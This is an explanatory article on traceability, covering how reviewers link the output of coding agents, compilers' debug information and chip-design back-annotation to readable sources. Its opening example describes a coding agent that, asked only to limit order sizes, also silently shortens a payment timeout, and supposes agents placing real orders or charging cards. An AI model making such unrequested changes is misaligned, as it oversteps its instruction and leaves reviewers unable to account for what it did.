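# Tracing the output of automated pipelines back to sources a reviewer can read

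## What a reviewer of automated output has to find out

Traceability, in engineering, is the ability to find the material that a process's output came from, or to find what became of a given piece of material. Software engineers have used the idea since the late 1960s, mostly to link written requirements, designs and code. It is also needed wherever automated steps turn text that people wrote into a result that people can hardly read. Compilers turn program text into machine instructions, chip design tools turn a hardware description into a layout of transistors and wires, data pipelines turn input tables into a single figure in a report, and AI coding agents turn a sentence of English into edits across many files. A reviewer then has to decide whether to accept the result, usually without reading all of it.

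Here, a pipeline is any series of automated steps of this kind. Its source is the human-readable material it starts from, such as program text, an input table or an instruction. Its output is everything it produces or changes, including side effects outside the files it was meant to change, such as a new row in a database. A trace link is a recorded connection between one piece of output and one piece of source.

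### One instruction, three changes

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs tools and edits code over many steps to carry out an instruction. Suppose someone at a company with a web shop tells an agent to reject orders above 100 units. The agent finds the code that accepts orders and adds a check, along with a test, a small program that places an order for 101 units and confirms that the shop refuses it. It also edits a settings file so that the shop waits 10 seconds for the payment service to respond instead of 30, although nobody mentioned this timeout.

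```
orders.py
+ if order.total_units > 100:
+     raise OrderRejected("over 100 units")

test_orders.py
+ def test_rejects_101_units():
+     assert_rejected(order(units=101))

settings.toml
- payment_timeout_seconds = 30
+ payment_timeout_seconds = 10
```

Programmers call such a list of added and removed lines a diff. Reviewers usually see it in a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that they approve or reject before anyone merges it. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists what a reviewer gets there: the description and discussion, the history of the proposed version, the results of automated tests and builds, the diff, and a box summarising what must still happen before a merge.

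The trajectory is the full record of the agent run that produced the pull request. It includes the instruction, the messages, and every tool call and result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop, the outcome is the current code and settings.

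### Five questions about the same change

The simplest question about any line is where it came from. For the new check, a trace link would connect two lines in `orders.py` to the instruction, perhaps with the time and the name of the person who typed it. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps such links for code written by agents. But the agent changed the timeout in the same run and in response to the same instruction, so an accurate record of origin also links the timeout line to "reject orders above 100 units". A reviewer would be wrong to conclude from that link that the instruction called for the timeout change.

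A reviewer has to find out whether the output means the same as the source. Suppose the agent had written "at least 100" instead of "more than 100". The shop would refuse an order for exactly 100 units, which the instruction allows. Or suppose the agent had applied the limit to each product in the order separately. The shop would then accept an order for 60 units of one product and 60 of another, 120 in total. The test with 101 units of one product passes in both faulty versions, and the trace links look the same as for the correct one. Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability* distinguishes two queries that sound alike. A program can list the test cases assigned to a requirement by following recorded links. But to list the tests that really test the requirement, somebody generally has to read them and think, unless the rules for creating links already guarantee it. Sometimes even careful reading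 can't show whether the output is right, because the person who typed the instruction never decided whether the limit applied to the order or to each product.

The timeout change also raises the question of whether the output contains anything nobody asked for. The test raises it too, since the instruction didn't mention one, but few reviewers would object to a test for the new rule. An addition can be legitimate without its own request if it follows from something somebody requested. If the agent had found that the new check could not work with the old timeout, the edit to the settings file would also follow from the instruction, and the reviewer would want that reasoning on record. But the reviewer has no reason for the change, which affects every customer whose payment takes between 10 and 30 seconds to go through.

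The reviewer also has to find out whether the version in use is the one they checked. They might read the diff on Monday, the agent might make another edit on Tuesday, and a colleague might merge everything on Wednesday. Engineers check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can in practice construct another file with the same one. If the hashes of the reviewed files match the hashes of the files now running in the shop, the files are the same. A match doesn't show that the review was any good, because a timeout that the reviewer overlooked on Monday would still be in the running files.

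Finally, the reviewer has to find out who decided to accept the change. A colleague may have approved it after seeing the title "Limit order size", or a rule may have merged it because its tests passed. The code alone doesn't show who accepted the change or whether they had the authority to do so. In the shop, the person entitled to set a limit on orders may have no say over how the company handles payments.

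### Requirements traceability

Software engineers first faced these questions with requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. "Reject orders above 100 units" is effectively a requirement, and Albu and colleagues observe that prompts to coding agents now play a similar role. In *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation*, Borg (2012) follows the idea back to the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, where one paper stated that a finished system should "contain explicit traces of the design process". By the 1980s, several development standards required teams to keep such information. Pinheiro quotes a 1984 standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which said that the origin of each requirement in a requirements document should be clear and that later documents should be able to refer to each one easily.

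Most researchers now cite the definition in Olly Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein's 1994 paper, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. It defines requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use and later revision. Forward tracing leads from a requirement to the parts of the design or code that carry it out. If the shop raises its limit to 200, an engineer can follow forward links to the check and the test, both of which now need editing. Backward tracing leads from the code to the requirement, and from the requirement to whatever gave rise to it. Pinheiro interprets this origin broadly, to include a person, a law or an argument.

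Gotel and Finkelstein also divided the life of a requirement at the moment when somebody writes it into the specification. The history after that moment is comparatively easy to record because it consists of files, while the earlier history consists largely of meetings, e-mails and opinions. Somebody may have chosen 100 units, for example, because the warehouse cannot pack more than that in a day. The agent's trajectory begins with the instruction, so a reviewer who follows every link back will find the number but not the reason for it, unless the person typed the reason as well.

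*Why don’t we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023) draws on focus groups and a survey of practitioners. It reports that tools had limitations, that the people who could supply links worked poorly with the people who later needed them, and that engineers often could not locate or reach the sources of a requirement. These problems were worse when the users of the links were split across several teams, while small teams with clear responsibilities had less trouble.

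Recording a link takes an engineer time today, and the benefit goes to somebody else, perhaps years later. A product owner told Ruiz and colleagues that the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who do the work. In their survey of 55 practitioners, 86% agreed that traceability was highly important and 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to doing more of it, though only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Most of the tracing was manual. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it largely through LinkedIn, Reddit and e-mail, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern fits the earlier studies. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024) reports that developers tend to avoid the extra work unless regulations require traceability. Safety standards such as ISO 26262 for cars do require it.

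Recorded links also go out of date. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, points out that requirements and code usually sit in separate tools, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without changing the traceability record. Reorganising code has a similar effect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on links between software artefacts, adds a cause that is easier to avoid. Teams create many links without deciding who will use them or for what, and then don't maintain them.

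One response is to have software reconstruct the missing links. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) credits a 2002 paper by Giulio Antoniol and four colleagues with a significant step in this direction. They used information retrieval, the family of techniques behind search engines, to match documentation to code. A person still has to confirm the suggested matches. Schlathölter would prefer to keep the links from decaying in the first place. In his design, a program generates a small code element for each requirement, and developers refer to that element wherever they implement or test the requirement. When someone withdraws the requirement and the element disappears, any code that still refers to it fails to compile, which should keep links from pointing at nothing. This helps the reviewer of the shop's pull request less than it might seem to, because a check with the wrong limit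 still compiles when the reference beside it is valid, and so does the timeout, which refers to no requirement.

### What was expected, and nothing else

Teams that trace requirements often keep the links in a matrix, with a row for each requirement and a column for each thing the team produced. For the shop it would look like this:

| Requirement | Check in `orders.py` | Test for 101 units | Payment timeout |
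|---|---|---|---|
| Reject orders above 100 units | implements it | tests it | no link |

A row without any links means that nobody has carried out the requirement. A column without any links means that some piece of output has no requirement to account for it. Write R for the set of things somebody asked for and O for the set of changes in the output. The demand that the agent did what was expected is then:

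*for every r in R, some o in O carries out r*

and the demand that it did only what was expected is:

*for every o in O, some r in R accounts for o*

The two lines have the same form but require very different amounts of work from a reviewer. R is short, and the reviewer knows it in advance; here it has one member. To confirm that the agent did what was expected, she finds the check on order size and makes sure its condition is right for every possible order. She can then stop, without opening the settings file. To confirm that the agent did nothing else, she has to go through all of O, which she did not write and whose size she does not control. A single unexplained item refutes the claim, so she cannot establish it until she has accounted for every item. This takes a minute with three changes, but it would take much longer if the same instruction had led to edits in 90 files, even though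 R would still have one member.

Tests mostly help with the first of these demands, because people write them for behaviour they have thought of. The test for 101 units passes whether the shop waits 30 seconds, 10 seconds or one second for a payment. An older test might catch the change if it simulated a slow payment, but someone would have had to think of slow payments beforehand.

Adding "and change nothing else" to the request would, taken literally, have ruled out the test and any supporting edit the check might need in another file. A list of everything that must stay the same would be far longer than the request. In *"And Nothing Else Changes"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter found the same difficulty in formal specifications of program procedures, which become long and hard to change without a way to say that a procedure changes only what its specification mentions.

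O also has to be complete before anyone can go through it. A diff covers only the files that the version-control system tracks. While working on the order limit, the agent might have installed a software package on the machine, or placed a real order for 101 units in the live shop to see what happened, and neither would appear in the diff. A reviewer who has found a reason for every line of the diff can vouch for the tracked files, but she still does not know whether the agent also changed a customer record or a warehouse queue, or charged somebody's credit card.

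## How compilers map machine code back to source lines

For decades, compilers have recorded which source lines their output came from, mainly to help programmers find bugs. Each machine instruction does something very small, such as adding two numbers. When a program crashes, the operating system can report the address of the instruction that failed, but the address alone doesn't show a programmer which source line to look at. Compilers can therefore produce extra data, called debug information, that lets a tool turn the address into a file and line and look up the variables the programmer named. Debuggers use it to pause a running program and show its state, and crash reporters and profilers use it too.

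Compilers also optimise most released programs, deleting, reordering and combining instructions to make them run faster. This damages the links back to the source, and programmers can't always avoid it. *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information* (Stinnett and Kell, 2024) points out that nobody can build the Linux kernel without optimisation, and that some bugs appear only in the optimised version of a program.

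### Tags, passes and tables

The compiler first translates the program text into a list of simple operations. It tags each one with a line, a column and a scope, which is the function or block that contains the code. It then makes many passes over the list, each applying one kind of improvement. A pass that moves or replaces an operation must also deal with its tag. LLVM is the open-source project behind the C compiler Clang, and its guide *How to Update Debug Info* sets out the options for people who write passes. They can preserve the old tag, merge the tags of several operations into one, or drop the tag, and they make this choice by hand for every transformation.

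After the last pass, the compiler writes the tags into a line table, which gives a file, line and column for each range of instruction addresses. On Linux and similar systems, the table follows a standard format called DWARF. DWARF also has records for variables, since optimisation can move a variable during a run. In an example from Stinnett and Kell, a variable starts in a processor register. Over the next range of addresses the program doesn't store it, so the debugger has to calculate its value by subtracting one register from another and dividing by four. A debugger can therefore sometimes show a variable that the compiler has removed, provided the compiler recorded the formula.

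Web developers use the same idea for generated text. They often write in another language than JavaScript, or shrink their JavaScript before publishing it, and a source map is a file that links the result to the original. Suppose a tool starts from this function:

```js
function isOver(limit, units) {
  return units > limit;
}
```

and shortens it to `function r(n,t){return t>n}`. Counting columns from zero, the source map would link column 23 of the short version, where the body uses `t`, to line 2, column 9 of the original and the name `units`. The browser can then show the original text and pause in it. A basic source map records positions and names, but it has no formulas for recovering a value.

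### One function, three optimisations

The C function `bill` below adds up the prices in an order, with a handling fee on each item, and sends the total with a code for express or ordinary delivery.

```c
 1  static int fee(int weight) {
 2      return weight * 3;
 3  }
 4
 5  void bill(int *prices, int n, int weight, int express) {
 6      int total = 0;
 7      for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
 8          total += prices[i] + fee(weight);
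 9      if (express)
10          send(total, 1);
11      else
12          send(total, 2);
13  }
```

Here is the line that each operation carries when the compiler applies three optimisations in turn, following LLVM's rules:

| Operation | Unoptimised | After inlining | After code motion | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set `total` to 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Count through the loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
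| Call `fee` | 8 | gone | gone | gone |
| Multiply the weight by 3 | 2 | 2, called from 8 | none | none |
| Add to `total` | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Test `express` | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Call `send` with 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (shared call) |
| Call `send` with 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 (shared call) |

When the compiler inlines `fee`, it copies the function's body into `bill` in place of the call. The multiplication still maps to line 2, and DWARF records that it belongs to a copy of `fee` called from line 8. But as Stinnett and Kell (2026) explain in *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees*, DWARF marks which instructions belong to an inlined function, not where a call begins or ends. If the program runs some instructions from `fee`, then some from `bill`, then some from `fee` again, a debugger can't tell whether `fee` ran twice or the compiler split up a single call.

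The weight never changes inside the loop, so the compiler next moves the multiplication in front of the loop, where it runs only once. Under LLVM's rules, the pass drops the multiplication's tag because the multiplication now runs even for an order with no items. The source would never reach line 2 for such an order, so a debugger that stopped there would show something that hadn't happened. Line 2 now has no instructions, so the debugger will never pause there, even if a programmer asks it to. The multiplication may still be assigned a line in the finished table, because by default LLVM may let the previous instruction's line carry over. In that case, the multiplication would appear to come from line 6.

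The two calls to `send` differ only in their second argument, so the compiler finally keeps one call and picks 1 or 2 beforehand. Huang, Liang and colleagues, in *Robustifying Debug Information Updates in LLVM via Control-Flow Conformance Analysis*, give LLVM's rule for merging the tags of operations on lines *l₁* to *lₙ*:

*l = l₁ if l₁ = l₂ = … = lₙ, and otherwise l = 0*

Line 0 means no line, since real line numbers start at 1. Columns follow the same rule, and the merged scope is the one the original scopes share, here the function `bill`. If `send` crashes, the crash report can still name `bill` as the caller, but it can't show whether the order was express. In a 2026 study, Stinnett and Kell found a similar case in the version-control program Git, where Clang had merged two calls that read the clock and assigned the merged call to line 0.

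### One instruction, at most one line

The shared call comes equally from two source lines, but DWARF ties an instruction to at most one. For a merged instruction, the compiler must therefore either drop the link or give one that is sometimes wrong. *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?* (Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small function with two return statements, on lines 4 and 6, that return the same value. GCC, the other major open-source C compiler, merged them into one instruction and assigned it to line 6. In the test program the function returned at line 4, so the debugger stopped on a line that never ran. Line 4 would have been wrong in runs where the function returned at line 6, and with no line at all the debugger would have shown neither return.

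It isn't always obvious whether a line mapping is wrong. Di Luna and colleagues reported a case in which Clang had rearranged a loop so that the processor executed a line early, although the source never reached it. The early execution had no visible effect. Arguably, the debugger should show what the machine does, but Clang's developers decided that it should show what the source would have done, and treated the step as a bug.

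For a reviewer, I-was-here evidence of this kind does more harm when it is wrong than when it is absent.

 

Suppose she wants to know why a customer got express delivery, and the debugger stops on line 10. She would conclude that `express` was set and look for whatever set it, and she would see no sign of a mistake on the screen. With line 0, she would know to check the value of `express` herself. Compiler developers also mostly prefer missing information to wrong information. In one LLVM bug that Stinnett and Kell examined in 2024, the debugger could show a variable with a new value before the program had stored that value in memory. The developers removed the debug information for that variable.

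The preference depends on the use, though. A profiler collects many samples, and compilers use the resulting profiles to decide what to optimise, so a missing line can do more harm than an occasional wrong one. LLVM therefore has an optional setting that keeps one of the merged lines, chosen arbitrarily but consistently. Missing lines are also a problem for a reviewer trying to account for every instruction, because she can't tell whether the compiler dropped the link on purpose, lost it by accident, or added code that never had a source line.

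A different format could avoid the dilemma. Di Luna and colleagues suggest letting an instruction map to several lines. In 2026, Stinnett and Kell proposed that debuggers compute the line from the program's state. For the shared call to `send`, such a debugger would show line 10 if `express` was set and line 12 otherwise, as long as the value of `express` was still stored somewhere.

### Counting wrong links and missing ones

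To find wrong links between machine code and source lines, Di Luna and colleagues generated random C programs and compiled each one with and without optimisation. They then stepped through both versions in a debugger and compared the results. Their main rule was that the optimised version must never appear to execute a line that the unoptimised version doesn't. Three more rules covered the chain of function calls leading to a line, the variables in scope there, and the values of function parameters. They reported 34 bugs: 23 in Clang and LLVM's debugger, 8 in GCC and its debugger, and 3 in the tools for the language Rust. Developers had confirmed 22 of them and fixed 14 by the time the paper came out. On a fixed set of 1,000 programs, three bugs caused nearly all of the 1,956 violations found in April 2020. By late June, after the fixes, the number of violations had fallen to 7.

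In another experiment, with 7,500 programs at each level of optimisation, they found 54 violations of the line rule at Clang's level 1 and only 3 at level 2. The test checks only the line information that the compiler keeps, so a compiler that discarded all of it would pass. They think level 2 had fewer violations simply because it discards more of this information.

*Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante and Di Luna, 2023) looks for gaps in debug information. In the paper's terms, a debugger can step on a line if the debug information maps at least one instruction to it. A variable is visible at that line if the debugger lists it there, and available if the debugger can also show its current value. In the optimised `bill`, the debugger can't step on line 2. The program doesn't use `weight` after the multiplication, so the compiler may reuse its register, and `weight` would then be visible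 at line 8 but not available.

An unoptimised build is little help in finding bugs of this kind. It has the value of `weight` at line 8, but that doesn't show whether the optimised program still contained the value and the compiler failed to record where. Assaiante and Di Luna relied instead on three conjectures about what a compiler ought to be able to record:

- If a program passes a variable to a function whose contents the compiler can't see, the variable should be available at the call.
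- When a line stores the result of a calculation in global memory, the variables in the calculation should be visible there if they are constants, or if the program may use them later and optimisation can't alter them.
- Once a function has assigned a value to a local variable, its availability can only stay the same or get worse until the next assignment.

Testing these conjectures on 1,000 random programs led to 38 reports. Developers had confirmed 24 of them: 11 in Clang, 10 in GCC and 3 in the debuggers. About half of the compiler problems involved variables with a constant value. In one, GCC determined that a variable was always zero at a certain point and removed it, but didn't record the zero, which would have taken a single entry. The conjectures come from experience with compilers and aren't theorems, so the number of confirmed reports matters more than the number of violations.

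They also measured the total loss, avoidable or not, on 5,000 random programs. They calculated the share of lines that a debugger could still step on, compared with an unoptimised build, and the average share of variables still available on the lines where it could stop in both builds. At GCC's level 1, the average share of available variables was 0.856, and a fix for one of the reported bugs raised it to 0.863. GCC's special level for debugging reached 0.876. These figures look high partly because they leave out every line the debugger could no longer stop on. Stinnett and Kell later summarised the study as finding an average of 0.15 to 0.25 of the theoretical maximum for levels 2 and 3 in recent versions of Clang and GCC, a range that presumably counts the missing lines as well.

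### What "complete" would mean

All these percentages depend on what counts as 100%. Unoptimised builds usually keep a variable in one place in memory for its whole scope, so a debugger can show a value even on lines before the program has assigned one, but that value is garbage. If an optimised build keeps the variable in a register, its debug information normally describes the variable only once it has a value, so the build scores below 100% even if nothing useful is missing.

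The baseline in the 2024 paper by Stinnett and Kell comes from the source text. They analyse the program to find *S*, the lines where a variable is in scope, and *D*, the lines where it has a value, and they leave out lines that compute nothing. With *B* for the lines where the debug information describes the variable, its coverage is:

*coverage = |B ∩ D| / |S ∩ D|*

If a variable is in scope for ten lines but has a value only on the last six, and the debug information describes it on three of those six, its coverage is 3/6. Dividing by the whole scope would give 3/10, and an unoptimised build would score 10/10 even though the variable holds garbage on four of the lines. The denominator of six comes from the source, so it is the same for every compiler.

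They applied the measure to Git, compiled with Clang 15 and GCC 13. Any optimisation lowered coverage substantially, and GCC's debugging level had the highest coverage among the optimised builds. At optimisation levels 2 and 3, the median variable had a coverage of 0.50 to 0.67, according to their later summary. Five other packages, including the video tool FFmpeg, gave similar results with Clang at level 2. They also reran the 2023 measurements on the same 5,000 random programs and found the same trends, with somewhat more variables available because they no longer counted lines where a variable had no value.

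The measure doesn't check whether the values are right, so a compiler could raise its score by inventing them. When LLVM's developers removed the misleading value described above, coverage fell, although the debugger had become more trustworthy.

### LLVM and GCC since 2025

In a June 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues described MetaLoc, a tool that watches the compiler at work instead of testing finished programs. It follows each pass as it creates, copies, moves and replaces operations, and works out which line tag each resulting operation should have, so that no path through the optimised program shows a line that the original path lacked. MetaLoc's results matched 30 of 31 past corrections by LLVM's developers. It also found 46 previously unknown errors in 18 passes, and LLVM's developers have accepted fixes for all of them. In 37 cases the pass had lost a line it should have kept, and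 in the other 9 it had given a wrong one. Eight of the errors dated from 2011 or earlier. Two passages in LLVM's guide also needed correcting.

An operation in a compiled program may lack a source line for a known reason or by mistake. *Save Our Source-Locations* (LLVM, 2025), a talk from October, presented labels that record the reason: the compiler generated the operation itself, a pass dropped the line deliberately, or nobody knows how to represent the right line. Another label marks temporary operations that should never reach the finished program. Developers can now search for operations with neither a line nor a label, which are probably mistakes. The labels don't yet help anyone who reviews the finished program, because LLVM tracks them only in special testing builds and treats them as missing lines in ordinary builds.

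Even when instructions are linked to the correct source lines, a debugger that follows them can jump back and forth, because the instructions for one line are often scattered among those for other lines. LLVM has also added a feature called Key Instructions to address this. It marks the instructions that matter most to each statement so that the debugger can skip the rest.

It is harder to judge how much all this has improved matters overall. Newer compilers mostly violated the 2023 conjectures less often than older ones. But in April 2026 Stinnett and Kell published a comparison of the function calls that debug information can recover from optimised and unoptimised runs, and newer compilers did worse. On Git, Clang 18 and GCC 14, both from 2024, diverged from the source more often than Clang 13 and GCC 11, both from 2021. GCC diverged far less than Clang in both generations. Clang got worse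 partly because it had begun to apply a function-call optimisation at level 1.

Most of the divergences were not simple compiler bugs. For instance, when a C program prints a fixed line of text with `printf`, the compiler may call the faster `puts` instead, and DWARF has no established way to record the substitution. If a programmer then asks the debugger to pause at `printf`, it doesn't pause or explain why. Fixing this would require extending DWARF or getting compiler developers to agree to use the existing format differently. The study also led to four bug reports, three for LLVM and one for GCC, and developers had confirmed three of the four by publication.

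### Right line, wrong result

Even a perfect line table would show a reviewer only where each instruction came from. If a faulty pass turned `weight * 3` into a multiplication by 5, the instruction could keep its tag, and the debugger would still take her to line 2. Within a pass, the statements that handle tags are separate from those that transform the program. One fix by Huang and colleagues added a single statement that drops a misleading tag without changing the calculation. Compiler developers consider it a bug if requesting debug information changes the instructions. Accurate tags therefore don't guarantee correct instructions, or vice versa. To learn whether the instructions do what line 2 specifies, the reviewer needs tests or a proof that compilation preserved the program's meaning. Neither would help if line 2 itself were wrong, for example because the fee should have been four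 times the weight. The link would take her to that line, but she would have to recognise the mistake herself.

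## How chip design tools carry late results back to the design text

Chip designers need more than a source location because some properties they care about don't exist until the last stages of the pipeline. For example, a hardware description can specify the right calculation but lead to a layout too slow to finish it in time. Design tools therefore use a process called back-annotation to attach results from the layout to an earlier description of the chip that engineers find easier to read.

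### From design text to layout

The engineer writes the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text describes registers, which store values and update when a clock signal ticks, and the logic that calculates each register's next value from the current ones. Designers call this level of description register-transfer level, or RTL. A synthesis program translates the text into a netlist, a list of logic gates, registers and the wires, or nets, that connect them. A placement program then gives each gate a position on the chip, and a routing program draws the metal wires to complete the layout. *LLMs in Digital EDA*, a 2026 perspective article on language models in chip design, notes that each layer of automation reduces engineers' visibility into the physical behaviour below it. Small changes to the text can have large and uncertain effects on speed, power and area.

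A chip's speed is hard to predict before layout, partly because signals take time to travel along wires and nobody yet knows how long the wires will be. The delay depends on each wire's resistance and capacitance, known as parasitics, which timing programs have to estimate at this stage. After routing, an extraction program calculates the parasitics from the geometry of the wires and writes them to a file. A delay calculator combines them with data about each type of gate to get a delay for every gate and wire. These delays are still calculated rather than measured on a manufactured chip, but they are based on the actual layout.

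Tools often exchange the delays in the Standard Delay Format (SDF), which Rajit Chandra designed in 1990 at the design-software company Cadence. In back-annotation, a program reads the SDF file and attaches each delay to the matching gate or wire in the netlist, so engineers can recheck the timing. The standard, published as IEC's *Delay and power calculation standards* (2004), also covers forward-annotation, which passes timing constraints to synthesis and layout tools.

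The standard distinguishes an empty delay entry from a delay of zero. A program that reads an empty entry must take no action, so a wire without a new value may keep an old estimate while its neighbours get extracted delays. A reviewer would want to know that before trusting the timing result.

### One path, before and after layout

Suppose a chip adds four 16-bit numbers at every tick of a clock with a period of 2 nanoseconds (ns):

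```verilog
20  always @(posedge clk)
21    total <= a + b + c + d;
```

All five names are registers, and line 21 stores the sum in `total` at each tick. The sum has to arrive slightly before the next tick, say 0.10 ns, or the register may store a wrong value. The required time is therefore 1.90 ns. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) gives the usual measure of whether a signal arrives in time:

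*slack = required time − arrival time*

Negative slack means that the path is too slow. Here are some made-up numbers for the slowest path, from the lowest bit of `a` to the highest bit of `total`:

| Part of the path | Estimate before layout (ns) | After extraction (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of register `a` | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gates | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Wires | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Arrival time | 1.70 | 2.10 |
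| Required time | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Slack | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The path passes on the estimate and fails on the extracted delays. The gates are a little slower too, since a longer wire is harder to drive. Most of the difference comes from a single wire, which the timing program had estimated at 0.05 ns. Its entry in the SDF file is:

```
(INTERCONNECT U41/Y U87/A (0.18:0.24:0.30))
```

The wire runs from output Y of gate U41 to input A of gate U87. The three numbers are its delays under the best, typical and worst operating conditions, and the check for late signals uses the worst. With these delays attached, a timing report can list the path gate by gate and show how much each step adds to the 2.10 ns total. The synthesis program generated the names U41 and U87, so they mean nothing to the engineer. But the path ends at a register named `total_reg[15]` in the netlist, and only line 21 assigns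 a value to `total`.

A link from U87 to line 21 could have existed right after synthesis, but it would have given her no reason to look there. The arithmetic on line 21 is correct, and a simulation that ignores delays would produce the right total every time. The 0.30 ns delay depends on where the routing program drew the wire, so it was unknown before routing. Back-annotation adds the delay to the netlist, and a location link connects the netlist to the design text. The result concerns only speed. Engineers use separate checks to confirm that the layout matches the netlist and that the netlist computes what the text specifies.

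*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which one line of a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers added four 16-bit partial sums in a single step. A coding agent tried to speed up the circuit but kept that line, and the result missed the required time by 1.73 ns after layout. The successful version added the partial sums in pairs, stored the two results in registers, and then added those together. To apply the same fix to the example above, the engineer would store `a + b` and `c + d` at the tick, then calculate `total` from them. No path would then run through all the additions before reaching a register, although the logic that uses `total` would need enough time for the last addition.

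She would also have to repeat the layout, because the new text produces different gates and wires. Wang and colleagues found that designs that appeared fast enough before layout often failed afterwards. *VeriLoC* (2025) describes a method for predicting slack for individual lines of Verilog. Such a prediction could draw attention to line 21 earlier, but it can't replace a check with the extracted delays.

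### Names that survive synthesis

In the example, the engineer could trace the result back to the design text because `total` had kept its name. *Aligning Netlist to Source Code using SynAlign* (Garg and Renau, 2025) reports that synthesis typically preserves only 5% to 20% of net names. Synthesis programs try to keep the names of registers in particular, which also helps the programs that check logical equivalence. Engineers can mark other signals "keep" or "don't touch", but this can prevent useful optimisations.

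Some programs attach a source attribute to each gate, giving the file and line it came from. Others record the source in the gate's name. *Architectural Analysis of FPGA Technology Impact* (2020), a study of FPGAs (chips that customers configure after manufacture), describes cells named after the Verilog element that generated them, so engineers can match timing results to that element. Links like these allow cross-probing, in which an engineer selects a gate in one view, such as the layout, and the program highlights it in the circuit diagram or shows its source line.

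The links often don't last through the whole flow. According to Garg and Renau, chips pass through several tools that don't share source locations. Optimisation also changes the circuit. Flattening removes the boundaries between modules, much as inlining does in software, and retiming moves registers to different points in the logic. If a synthesis program moved the register for `total` into the middle of the additions, the register would no longer hold the total, so its name would be misleading. The program may also use one adder for two lines that never need it at the same time. That adder has two sources, like the merged call to `send` in the compiler example.

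Even when a link back to the design text survives, it can be too coarse to identify the relevant code. In one processor design, Garg and Renau found 122 registers that all pointed to the line where a single `always` block began. They report that the engineers who write the design text and those who work on the layout typically meet every week to trace slow paths by hand, and that, to make the tracing easier, some teams avoid flattening the module hierarchy.

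SynAlign tries to reconstruct the links between the netlist and the design text after synthesis. It makes a graph from each and starts from the names that appear in both. It then matches other nets by their position between points it has already matched. In manual checks, it found the correct source line for 50% to 93% of the nets tested, depending on the design and the optimisation. It was always correct for nets whose known start and end points all matched, and for nets whose neighbours all came from one line. Looser matches were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a reviewer would need to know which kind of match she had. To know the right answers, the researchers had to protect the test nets from optimisation, so accuracy may be lower for logic that synthesis has reshaped completely.

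If the design text is missing, a tool has nothing to link its results to. *RTLREX* (2026) presents a method that uses a language model to recover readable RTL from a netlist of gates. A reviewer can read the recovered RTL, but it is not the text the engineers originally wrote.

### When the design text is itself generated

Sometimes the Verilog is generated. Chisel is a hardware language built on the programming language Scala. Its library converts a design into a simpler language called FIRRTL, which the CIRCT compiler can turn into Verilog. Zhang, Asgar and Horowitz (2022), in *Bringing Source-Level Debugging Frameworks to Hardware Generators*, compare generated RTL to assembly code. They reproduced a known bug in the RocketChip processor, where a line of Chisel permanently switched on a signal named `dcmp.io.signaling`. That line is short and readable, but the related Verilog is full of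 generated names such as `_GEN_23` and `_toint_T_2`, and the original conditions are hard to recognise in it.

To trace a slow gate in such a chip, an engineer therefore needs one link from the gate to a line of Verilog and another from that line to a line of Chisel. Chisel provides the second link through source locators, which are file names and line numbers attached to the FIRRTL statements. They can appear as comments in the Verilog. If either link is wrong, the engineer ends up at the wrong line of Chisel.

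Zhang and colleagues built hgdb, a debugger that uses this information during simulation. It builds a table that links Chisel lines and variables to Verilog signals. An engineer can pause at a line of Chisel and see the simulated values under the names she wrote. hgdb slowed simulation by less than 5%. The table omits variables that the compiler has removed, unless the engineer uses a debug mode that blocks optimisation.

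CIRCT's developers have accepted a similar trade-off. *Debug Dialect*, the documentation for CIRCT's debug information, calls that information "best effort" and says that tracking it "affects the output". Tracking may block some optimisations, so a circuit compiled with it can differ from one compiled without it, which developers of C compilers would treat as a bug. In return, CIRCT can record how to reassemble values it has split up. If a request becomes three separate signals in the Verilog, for example, a debugger can still show them together under the name `req`.

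Brand, Cromjongh and colleagues (2025), in *ChiselTrace*, use the links to follow a wrong value backwards through a simulation. They changed a processor's XOR instruction so that it performed OR, and a test program then produced 9 instead of 8. Their tool traced the 9 to the altered line of Chisel. With the tool they inspected 19 statements, compared with 27 by hand, but compiling and simulating took about 50% longer. They had planted this single fault themselves, so the saving on an unknown bug could be quite different.

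Engineers can also generate circuits from C, which is called high-level synthesis. A source line then doesn't reliably show what the hardware is doing at a given moment. *Extending programs with debug-related features, with application to hardware development* (2017) explains that several lines may run at once, and that a line's result may arrive some clock cycles later, after part of the next line has started. Stepping through clock cycles can be more useful than stepping through lines. *Allowing Software Developers to Debug HLS Hardware* (2015) describes a debugger from 2003 that let users step through the source while the circuit advanced one cycle at a time. Another debugger, Inspect, adds circuits to the design to collect debugging data, so the hardware being observed differs slightly from the original design.

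### Language models that use the links

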